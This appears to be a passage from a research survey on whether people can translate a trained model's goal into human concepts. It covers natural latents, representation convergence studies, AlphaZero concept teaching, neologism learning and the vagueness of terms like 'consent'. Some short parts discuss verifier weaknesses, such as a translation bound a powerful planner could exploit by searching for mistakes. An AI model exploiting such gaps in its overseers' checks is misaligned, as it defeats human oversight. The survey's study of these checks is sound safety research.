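The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, and the division affects which latents are natural. Three flips of a coin have no natural latent if each flip is a separate part, because one flip gives too little information about the bias. Two large batches of flips, each treated as one part, do have one, at least approximately. Similarly, you can't tell from a single carbon atom that it belongs to a dog, but you can from a paw or a blood sample. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts that are separated in space or time, a choice that very different minds could plausibly share.

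It is harder to make sure that *X₁* and *X₂* mean the same thing to both agents. If they are sensor readings, people can check the machine's predictions against their own. But a theft that leaves no trace in the readings is not redundant over them, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If *X₁* and *X₂* are the physical contents of the vault at two times, both probably record the theft. But to compare predictions about those contents, people would first have to translate the machine's representation of them, which is part of the original problem.

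A machine can easily meet the mediation assumption, but meeting it may achieve little. A language model's predictions about the second half of a text depend on the first half only through its activations, so the full set of activations mediates. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a layer normally keeps enough information to identify the input. Every function of the input is then also a function of that layer, whether or not the function is natural. The theorem adds something only where the machine has compressed its input into a smaller set of latents that still mediates.

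People meet the assumption less easily. Temperature explains almost everything that two regions of a gas have in common, but few everyday concepts explain so much. Two photographs of the same dog share its breed, its age and the mud on its coat, which the concept "dog" does not specify. A mediator made of human concepts would usually have to combine a great many of them, and a translation of the machine's goal might need them all.

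### What the approximate theorem bounds

When the conditions hold approximately, the theorem limits how uncertain someone who knows one agent's latent can be, on average, about the other agent's concept. If the average uncertainty about a yes-or-no concept is 0.12 bits, the best guess can be wrong in up to 6% of cases. The error rate reaches 6% when the translation is perfect 88% of the time and no better than a coin flip otherwise.

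The average is weighted by the probabilities the agents agree on, so a translation can be wrong every time in some rare kind of situation and barely change the average. The bound also doesn't depend on how much a mistake matters, so it is a poor safeguard when something is searching for mistakes, as a powerful planner might if people used the translation to score its plans.

### Welfare and consent

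Natural latents would help most if they included the things people value. Welfare and consent are good test cases because neither has an obvious physical definition.

Welfare and consent could qualify as natural latents. A person's welfare affects their face, voice, sleep, hormones and later accounts of how they felt, and a doctor and a friend with different evidence often reach the same conclusion about it. Consent leaves traces in both people's memories and often in their messages. Consent depends partly on convention, but so do laws, and any mind trying to predict judges, police officers and citizens has reason to track the laws because the conduct of many of them reflects those laws. Finding such a concept in a machine requires the concept to be redundant, meaning that it can be inferred from separate parts of the evidence, but it needn't explain everything else those parts have in common.

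But redundancy is hard to satisfy, because each part must be enough by itself. Someone in constant pain may look and sound well. A signature looks the same whether or not the signer was misled, and the evidence of the deception may exist in only one place. Larger parts would contain more of the evidence. The complete states of someone's brain on Monday and on Tuesday probably each record whether they freely agreed to something on Sunday. But nobody can tell from a brain state whether someone consented, so people couldn't check that the two states matched on this point.

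The appearance of consent may also satisfy the condition better than consent does, since a forged or coerced agreement is usually designed to look genuine whichever evidence is checked. The theorem would then guarantee that the machine's latents determine the appearance of consent. A verifier searching for a well-recorded concept that matched people's judgements could find the appearance and label it "consent".

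The theorem also doesn't address one kind of disagreement. Two people may make the same predictions about everyone's behaviour, but one may think that welfare consists of pleasure and the other that it consists of getting what one wants. If pleasure and satisfied desires both leave enough traces, the machine's latents determine both, but the theorem doesn't establish which of them is welfare.

To read a machine's goal, a verifier may only need the thing the machine pursues to be a natural latent, even if human values are not. That thing could be something people don't value at all. If a machine has learned to maximise smiling, its goal is probably easier to translate than a goal of improving people's welfare, because almost any photograph of a person shows whether they are smiling.

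## Whether trained models converge on human concepts

The natural latent theorems guarantee a translation only for concepts of the right kind, and only experiments can show whether trained models form such concepts. There is some reason to expect that they do, because large models learn from text and images that people made, and researchers find many recognisable concepts in them. Some of these models learn only from text and never see colour. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier experiment which found that the distances between colours in such models closely match the differences people perceive. They got roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours appear together in photographs. If most concepts are like this, a verifier may have little translating to do.

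The hope that trained models converge on human concepts combines two claims, that models come to resemble each other and that they come to resemble people. Most of the research tests only the first claim. If that claim is true, researchers can reuse what they learn about one network on the next, but they still have to translate the first network's concepts into human terms.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

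Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different data with different objectives. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data as shadows on the wall. They expected convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

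They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world made of separate events. Each sensor records every event in its own way and never confuses two events. A common training method teaches a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The network does best when the similarity between its activations for observations *a* and *b* is

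*⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c*,

where *P(a, b)* is the probability that the two occur close together and *c* is a constant. Since no sensor confuses events, these probabilities are the same for images as for text. A network trained on images and one trained on text would therefore learn the same similarities, apart from the constant. Real captions break the assumption, because one caption can fit many photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions increased the agreement.

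Huh and colleagues tested real models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they listed the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They then listed the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to that image's caption, and counted how many items the two lists shared. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average fraction shared. More capable language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

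### What the re-examinations found

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities at once instead of only the nearest neighbours. Let the rows of *X* and *Y* be two models' activations for the same inputs, with each column shifted to average zero. Then

*CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)*,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 when the two models' tables of similarities match apart from scale.

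Large models can get a high CKA by chance. If each activation contains many numbers and there are few inputs, even unrelated activations look somewhat similar. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with many layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both problems in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and rerunning the whole comparison each time. They found the score *τ* that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and replaced each real score *s* with (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or with zero if that was negative.

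When they applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which is that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement.

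Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the correction can itself remove a trend. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and the correction depends on the layers where it is highest, even if other layers produced the best match. In one family of three models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend had the same sign before and after correction in all four families they tested. But in one family, normalising the activations differently reversed the trends for both CKA and nearest neighbours. It is therefore unsettled whether larger models agree more about the overall arrangement.

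In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are. They connected all 1,024 items with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length, and found that the trees of more capable models shared more links. Agreement weakened considerably when the links also had to be similar in length. Only 35% of the original score remained when a length mismatch of about 10% reduced a link's credit by nearly two-thirds. Shi and colleagues reply that such a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. The trees are therefore weak evidence of agreement beyond near neighbours.

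Even the agreement about near neighbours may be rough. In a collection of 1,024 photographs, one car may be a neighbour of another only because there are few other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million items. The score between images and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008, whereas pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With more items to choose from, a vision model might pick cars in the same pose while a language model picks captions about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable if the lists of neighbours grew to 1% of the collection, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine distinctions. They also found that recent language models' agreement with vision models levelled off, even as the language models improved on reasoning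 tests.

Shi and colleagues point out that matching the ten nearest neighbours is a stricter test in a larger collection, so the fall comes at least partly from the change of scale. But a verifier may need the stricter test. A goal could depend on whether a patient is asleep or sedated, and two models could agree on "person in bed" without agreeing on that. Some of Koepke's other measurements are more encouraging, because the models seem to share some fine structure. When the captions were long, images and text agreed on the order of distances within a category 77–85% as well as two vision models did, compared with 51–58% for the order of all distances.

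In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that models might agree about neighbours but not distances because they represent the same attributes of each object with different weights. Objects that share many attributes would then be close together in every model, but not equally close. In support of this, they found that sparse autoencoder features often match better across models than the activations they came from. This is encouraging for translation because verifiers usually try to label features. However, language models and text-embedding models agreed less about rare words than common ones, so translations may be least reliable for concepts that seldom appear in training data.

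### Untrained networks score higher

Models can have high similarity scores without any training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 test questions. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while pairs of untrained models with random weights averaged 0.864. Untrained models also scored higher on a nearest-neighbour measure, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained ones.

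An untrained network has learned no concepts, so its score must come from the questions and from the design it shares with the other networks. For example, questions with many words in common probably produce similar activations in any network of this type. The shuffling method wouldn't correct for this, because untrained networks do respond alike to the same questions. Comparisons between language models therefore need an untrained baseline as well. The problem is less serious when one network receives images and the other receives captions, because their inputs differ.

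Trained models also agreed more in their early layers than in their late ones. Usama and Chang divided each network at the layer where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models process questions similarly but produce answers differently. Some of the difference may come only from vocabulary, since late layers prepare the next piece of text and model families divide text differently. Still, a goal affects what a model does, so a verifier would especially like to understand the layers that determine the output, where models differ most.

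### Comparing models with people

Even perfect agreement among models would not establish what their concepts refer to. Landau and Keren point out that similarity scores of this kind can't solve the disjunction problem, since two models could match exactly while both represent "dog or fox at dusk" rather than "dog".

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared 21 language models directly with people, using a task that psychologists had already given to people. The task was to list the properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, or creativity. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories, covering the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and associations with other words. For each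 category, they measured whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from a model.

The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between people. Larger models did not reliably do better. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. The models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They also resembled each other much more than they resembled people, so agreement among models is poor evidence that they share human concepts.

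The two correlations probably exaggerate the difference. The 0.97 is an estimate of how well the averages of two groups of people would agree, and a single person's answers would match a group's average less closely. The task also measures what a concept brings to mind, which can differ between people who apply the concept to the same cases. A judge and a victim of crime may associate "justice" with different things and still agree on which verdicts were just.

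Studies using other tasks have found closer agreement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 represent 4,442 words. The models agreed strongly with people on dimensions such as emotion, but less well on the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the senses and movement, which the study links to learning from images. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the representations that language models form when they infer a concept from context. These representations predicted people's judgements well and closely matched patterns of brain activity.

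Chlapanis and colleagues also asked their models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 between people. For the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and only 32% when listing. Since the nouns were the same, the task must explain most of the difference, rather than everyday objects being easier to agree about than abstract ideas. The models can rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, but they don't draw on this as people do when describing the word freely.

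Chlapanis and colleagues found traces of the same dimensions inside two Gemma models. For most dimensions, the best sparse autoencoder feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Choosing the best of many features inflates these figures somewhat, just as choosing the best pair of layers inflates CKA. Even if the features are real, a verifier who finds one can't assume that the model uses it whenever a person would use the corresponding concept.

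### Shared data and other kinds of training

A less ambitious explanation for the agreement among models is that they all learn from photographs, text and code that people produced. People decided what to photograph and which details to mention, so the models may be converging on the human record of the world instead of the world itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models develop similar structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation of it, partly because reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers often try to build human-like systems, which could cause convergence. They also say that robotics has not shown as much convergence, and that a system built for one purpose, such as predicting protein shapes, may have little in common with others.

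Shared data can't be the whole explanation, because the training method also matters. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to compress and reconstruct the same data. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 500 pairs passed their tests of agreement, even in the limit of unlimited data, because each network kept traces of its random starting weights. Adding a standard penalty on large weights made agreement reliable. A linear map could undo these differences, so they would not be much of a problem for a verifier.

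The shared-data objection only slightly weakens the case for optimism about today's language models. If human text gives a model human-like concepts, a verifier can look for them regardless of why they are there. The objection matters when someone uses results from language models to predict what other systems will be like, especially systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning or on data that people had no part in making.

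One reply is that varied tasks cause convergence more than shared data does. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports this with a theorem, and argues that the key factor is how diverse and comprehensive the tasks are. A system trained by reinforcement learning on enough different tasks might then form familiar concepts. But the tasks would also have to depend on the distinctions people care about. For example, a system could learn to run many different factories without needing to represent whether a worker had consented to something.

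Researchers have little direct evidence about such systems. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions. Studies of further training in existing models give some reason to doubt convergence. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model that had learned from captions, agreed less with language models after further training on image classification. Chlapanis and colleagues found that language models were moderately closer to people before the later training that turns them into assistants, which usually includes reinforcement learning. That comparison is imperfect because models without the later training need worked examples in the prompt, which can change the kinds of answers they give.

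## Machine concepts with no human counterpart

A system that learns without human data is especially likely to form concepts that people don't have. When a verifier finds an unfamiliar concept in a machine, there are three possibilities. People may have the concept but no word for it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a cosy warmth among friends that English speakers know but can't name in one word. People may lack the concept but be able to learn it, as chess beginners learn to recognise standard attacks. Or they may be unable to express it adequately.

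A verifier could still read a goal that involves unnamed or unfamiliar concepts, given longer labels for the unnamed ones and some teaching for the unfamiliar ones. Only a concept that cannot be expressed in human terms would make a goal permanently unreadable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls concepts "alien" if a model relies on them but people could never understand them. It argues that interpretability research makes sense only if few important concepts are alien, an assumption it calls explanatory optimism. In the strong version, people with enough time, good explanations and memory aids could understand everything important to the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems. In the weak version, they could understand most of it. Both versions are conjectures, and the paper does not argue for either.

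### Counting the distinctions a model could make

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that language models may use distinctions that no human concept adequately captures. They call these xeno-representations. A counting argument is part of the case for taking them seriously.

1. Treat the possible internal states of a model at one layer as an infinite set. Any subset of these states defines a property, which the states in the subset have and the others lack.
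2. A description is a finite string of words, mathematics or code. All such strings could go in one endless numbered list.
3. Georg Cantor proved that an infinite set has more subsets than any such list can hold.
4. So some properties have no description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so each has a finite number of states, *N*, and 2ᴺ properties. One could describe any property by listing its states, but most properties have no description much shorter than that list.

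Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show which ones trained models use. But we can already rule out properties that have no finite description, because a model's weights and code are a finite description of everything it computes. A small case shows how weights describe a property. Suppose a layer has 20 units, each either on or off. It has about a million possible states, so a typical property of those states takes about a million bits to describe. A unit in the next layer might read those 20 units using 20 weights and a threshold. At 16 bits per number, 336 bits specify exactly which states turn it on.

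Even if a machine concept can be described, people might not be able to understand the description. A file of weights describes every distinction a model makes, but nobody can read it and see what those distinctions are about. Counting properties doesn't show how many useful distinctions lack a description short enough for a person to follow.

Researchers mostly find familiar concepts in models, but Pierucci and colleagues argue that the methods favour such concepts. Probes need human labels, and researchers usually judge sparse autoencoder features by whether someone can label them. This is a good reason not to treat the findings as a survey of what models contain, but it isn't evidence that models have concepts with no human counterpart, or "xeno-representations", and all the paper's examples are hypothetical. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence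 in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" describes these roughly, but the model might be tracking something more exact. Someone who studied enough examples might learn what it was, which would show that the concept had been unfamiliar but not beyond human understanding.

AI agents that train together provide a better reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. In earlier experiments that Pierucci and colleagues cite, some of these agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly for them but were hard for people to interpret. Others started with ordinary language and drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. However, a code that is hard to interpret can still express familiar concepts.

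### Identifying a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified one when they can locate it, find the same pattern again and change it with consistent effects, even if they can't say what it refers to. To find xeno-representations, Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns that recur across many contexts and affect behaviour when researchers change them, but that nobody can label consistently. Comparing each intervention with a random change of the same size would help rule out effects that any disturbance would cause.

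The labelling criterion is the weak part of this proposal. Labels may be inconsistent because the pattern mixes several ordinary concepts, or because nobody has yet looked at the right examples. The search can therefore find candidates, but it can't establish that a concept is inexpressible in human terms.

Identifying a component is still useful to a verifier when nobody knows what it represents. Suppose an agent always chooses the plan that most increases component 4,117. The verifier can record when the component is active, look for a similar pattern in other models, and suppress it to see which behaviour stops. The verifier can also predict which of two new plans the agent will choose, by running the network on both and comparing the component's values. But without knowing what the component represents, the verifier can't say whether the goal is acceptable, or what kind of plan would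 increase the component most. This is enough to justify precautions, such as holding back any plan that increases the component by an unusual amount, but not to justify trusting the agent with plans that nobody can check.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the program's activations, although it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

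AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared a continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a direction *v* in its activations such that

*v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ* at every step *t*,

where *z⁺ₜ* and *z⁻ₜ* are the activations along the better and worse continuations. Many directions can meet this condition, so they chose the one with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁, which tends to use few of the activation's numbers. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed about the best move.

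Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First they tested whether another AI could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the later version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from human games could, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

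Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

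Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues had trouble saying what the concepts were. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the enemy king's defences, and later gives up its queen for two less valuable pieces. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice close to AlphaZero's own king. The researchers suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats for long-term aims, but they say it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. People may therefore be able to use a machine's concept before anyone can put it into words.

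The grandmasters' improvement could have other causes. The sample was tiny, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Unlike the student networks, they had no comparison group that trained on random positions. Finding the right move also doesn't prove that a player has the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test, in which a person predicts the concept's value for new examples and researchers compare the predictions with the machine's own values. A verifier would need to pass a test like that, because reading a goal requires knowing which cases its concepts cover. We also can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people, because the first filter kept only those that a weaker AI could learn.

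### New words for a frozen model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for machine concepts. They accept that existing words might be enough to describe any concept, but say the descriptions would often be too long to use, like describing a house every time one mentioned it. They also think a new word would discourage researchers from assuming that a machine's concept matches a familiar one. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, warn of a similar mistake, in which people make a model understandable by supplying their own abstractions and then attribute those abstractions to the model. Researchers who name a concept still have to find out what it means.

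Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* on Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The researchers added a new word and trained only that word's embedding. Each training example used the new word to ask for a kind of answer, and paired this request with a response that had a particular quality, such as brevity or flattery.

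The researchers then asked the model itself what the new word meant, whereas other methods train a second model to turn activations into text. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it changed the responses in the same way the word did.

The team did this for seven qualities and measured how much of the gap between the model's usual responses and the training examples each prompt closed. The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. Long descriptions, which another model condensed from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, closed 83%. The first synonym Gemma gave closed only 25%.

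A description can score well and still be wrong. One word stood for incorrect answers, and its description included instructions to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. The description closed 127% of the gap, meaning the responses scored as even more incorrect than the training examples. But answering incorrectly and writing gibberish are different concepts, and the score doesn't distinguish them. Many synonyms were also flawed because they reflected the new embedding's starting point, which was a copy of the embedding for "single" or "accurate". For a word that made the model say "like" as often as possible, Gemma suggested "solitary" and "lone".

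Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers, after claiming that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because their effect on models seems unrelated to their meaning for people. Brevity is a familiar concept, but a verifier who found "lack" in a model's account of itself would probably misunderstand the word without testing its effect.

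People chose all seven qualities, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can explain a concept people lack. Two other experiments came closer to showing this. In one, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for responses to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when given the word, compared with 28% when given five examples. The definition is easy to state, but a person couldn't reliably tell which responses fit it by reading them. In the other, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word for responses that a Gemma model rated highly. When they used the word to ask for extremely good responses, the model's average rating was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Neither experiment tested whether a person could learn the concept.

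### Concept frustration

These methods start from a concept that someone has already noticed, but a verifier also needs a way to tell when a concept is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for cases where a missing concept makes the known ones seem inconsistent. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, a diver gets closer to both poles at once, and the person can't explain this without the concept of depth.

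To detect this in a network, Parisini and colleagues train one model that must use a list of human concepts to make its predictions, and a sparse autoencoder. They then compare the directions of two known concepts, 1 and 2, with one of the autoencoder's features, *j*. The three are frustrated if

*sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ S₂ⱼ)*,

where *Z₁₂* is the similarity between the known concepts, and *S₁ⱼ* and *S₂ⱼ* are their similarities to the feature. For example, suppose the known concepts have a similarity of −0.6, but each has a similarity of −0.5 to the feature. The product of the last two is +0.25, which has the opposite sign to −0.6, so the feature frustrates the pair with a strength of 0.25. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the answer to the task. In 50 simulations of each world, this measure found more frustration on a round Earth than on a flat one, whereas ordinary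 geometric similarity found no significant difference.

The team also tried the method on two tasks with real data. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 headlines using positive and negative sentiment, with sentiment intensity as the missing concept. The second was to distinguish gulls from terns using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the missing concept. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts was higher when the model lacked the third. The evidence is thin, with a *p*-value of 0.0488 each time, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also knew which concept was missing and had chosen examples with the right pattern of correlations. All the missing concepts were familiar ones, so the method has not yet found a gap in human understanding.

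A verifier could use a high score as a reason to examine the feature responsible. A low score would be less informative, because a missing concept causes no frustration if it is unrelated to the known ones. In the simulated flat world, depth still affected the answer to the task but not the distances to the poles, so the known concepts seemed consistent even though the list was incomplete.

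## Vague and open-ended human value concepts

A translation also depends on the human concept used to express it, and many words people use to judge goals have no definite meaning in some cases. A verifier might understand a machine's concept perfectly and still be unable to say whether it matches "harm" or "consent", because people have never fully settled what those words cover.

### How words leave cases open

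A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Some cases are borderline only because information is missing. For example, detectives could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses "absolute borderline case" for a case that no inquiry could settle, such as whether a man 1.8 metres tall is tall.

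Vague words lead to the sorites paradox. A one-day-old human is a child, and anyone who is a child today will surely still be a child tomorrow. But repeating that step 36,499 times implies that a 100-year-old is a child. "Harm" has the same problem. One more second of headache never seems to turn a trivial discomfort into a harm, yet years of headache are certainly harmful.

A vague word has no clear boundary, whereas an ambiguous word has several separate meanings. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that "harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and someone who specifies emotional harm still has to decide how much distress counts.

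In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described another kind of gap, which he called open texture. A word has open texture if a case could arise where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his example of a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Our past use of "cat" doesn't determine whether this would still be one. People can reduce vagueness by agreeing, say, to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards, but they can't close a gap that nobody has thought of. "Same person" also has open texture, as in John Locke's example of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. Past use of "same person" fits both "same body" and "same memories", because the two have always occurred together.

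Many philosophers make an exception for words such as "gold", because scientists can discover gold's chemical composition and use it to decide unforeseen cases. Consent has no chemical composition, so this exception is little help in deciding what counts as consent.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied Waismann's idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars are in the rule's core, where everyone agrees it applies. A child's electric toy car is in what Hart called the penumbra, where there are reasons both for and against applying the rule. Hart thought lawmakers can't avoid such cases, partly because they can't foresee everything and partly because they haven't decided what they want in situations they never imagined. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they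 had not weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars. Similarly, a broken leg is in the core of "harm", while an AI companion that makes someone happier but less interested in other people is probably in the penumbra.

People may also disagree about a word even when each is sure what it means. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some concepts inevitably lead to endless disputes about their proper use. Such a concept expresses approval of something that can change unpredictably and has several parts, which people rank differently. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use. Gallie added that all sides must trace the concept to a shared model or tradition, and that their competition must plausibly help to develop it. Otherwise they might be confusing two concepts. One of his examples is social justice, which some people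 understand as rewarding merit and others as giving everyone who cooperates a decent life. "Welfare" fits most of this description, because people rank comfort, achievement and independence differently. Gallie thought no general principle could decide between the rival uses.

### The argument against a correct translation

A correct translation must match the human concept, at least in the cases that a machine's goal might bring about. In some of those cases, the human concept doesn't determine whether it applies. A machine concept with a sharp boundary always does, so it can't match, and a system that acts on it settles a question people had left open. Hart criticised judges who settled such questions by giving a rule one fixed meaning for every future case, because doing so decides issues "in advance, but also in the dark".

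Suppose an AI may schedule an operation only if the patient has consented. Some patients sign the form after taking a sedative. Everyone agrees that a signature counts as consent after 1 mg and doesn't after 6 mg. Between 2 mg and 5 mg, people have no settled answer, even when they know everything about the patient's state of mind. The AI's concept stops applying at 3 mg. Its activations can vary gradually, but it must either schedule the operation or not, so its behaviour has a boundary somewhere. Whether a verifier may call this concept "consent" depends on what vagueness is.

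### What the theories of vagueness imply

Epistemicists hold that every vague word has an exact boundary, which nobody can know. For example, consent might end at exactly 3.4 mg. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, thinks the boundary depends on how many speakers use the word, in a way that is very hard to trace. He also argues that we can know a word applies only if it would still apply in slightly different cases, since otherwise we would be right by luck. On this view the argument fails, because every case has an answer and a correct translation exists. But the verifier can't identify that translation, and should report that the machine's boundary could be too low by as much as 2 mg or too high by as much as 1 mg.

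*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) connects epistemicism with AI systems that learn people's preferences from their behaviour, on the assumption that there is a definite answer to find. But on Williamson's version of epistemicism, such systems would not find the exact boundary of "consent" by observing more of how people use the word.

Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. They call a statement true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. "The patient consented" is true after 1 mg and neither true nor false after 4 mg. "The patient either consented or didn't" is still true after 4 mg, because it is true wherever we draw the line.

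We can apply the same test to the translation. "The machine's concept is consent" is true if we draw the line at 3 mg and false if we draw it elsewhere, so it is neither true nor false. The argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that no sharp translation is definitely correct. No boundary between 2 mg and 5 mg is definitely wrong either. The verifier can report which patients have consented on every sharpening, which have consented on none, and what the machine does with the rest.

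One objection is that supervaluationists must accept that some exact dose ends consent, since this is true on every sharpening, while denying that this is true of any particular dose. Another problem is that "acceptable sharpening" is itself vague. If 2 mg is the lowest acceptable boundary, one can ask why 1.9 mg isn't acceptable too.

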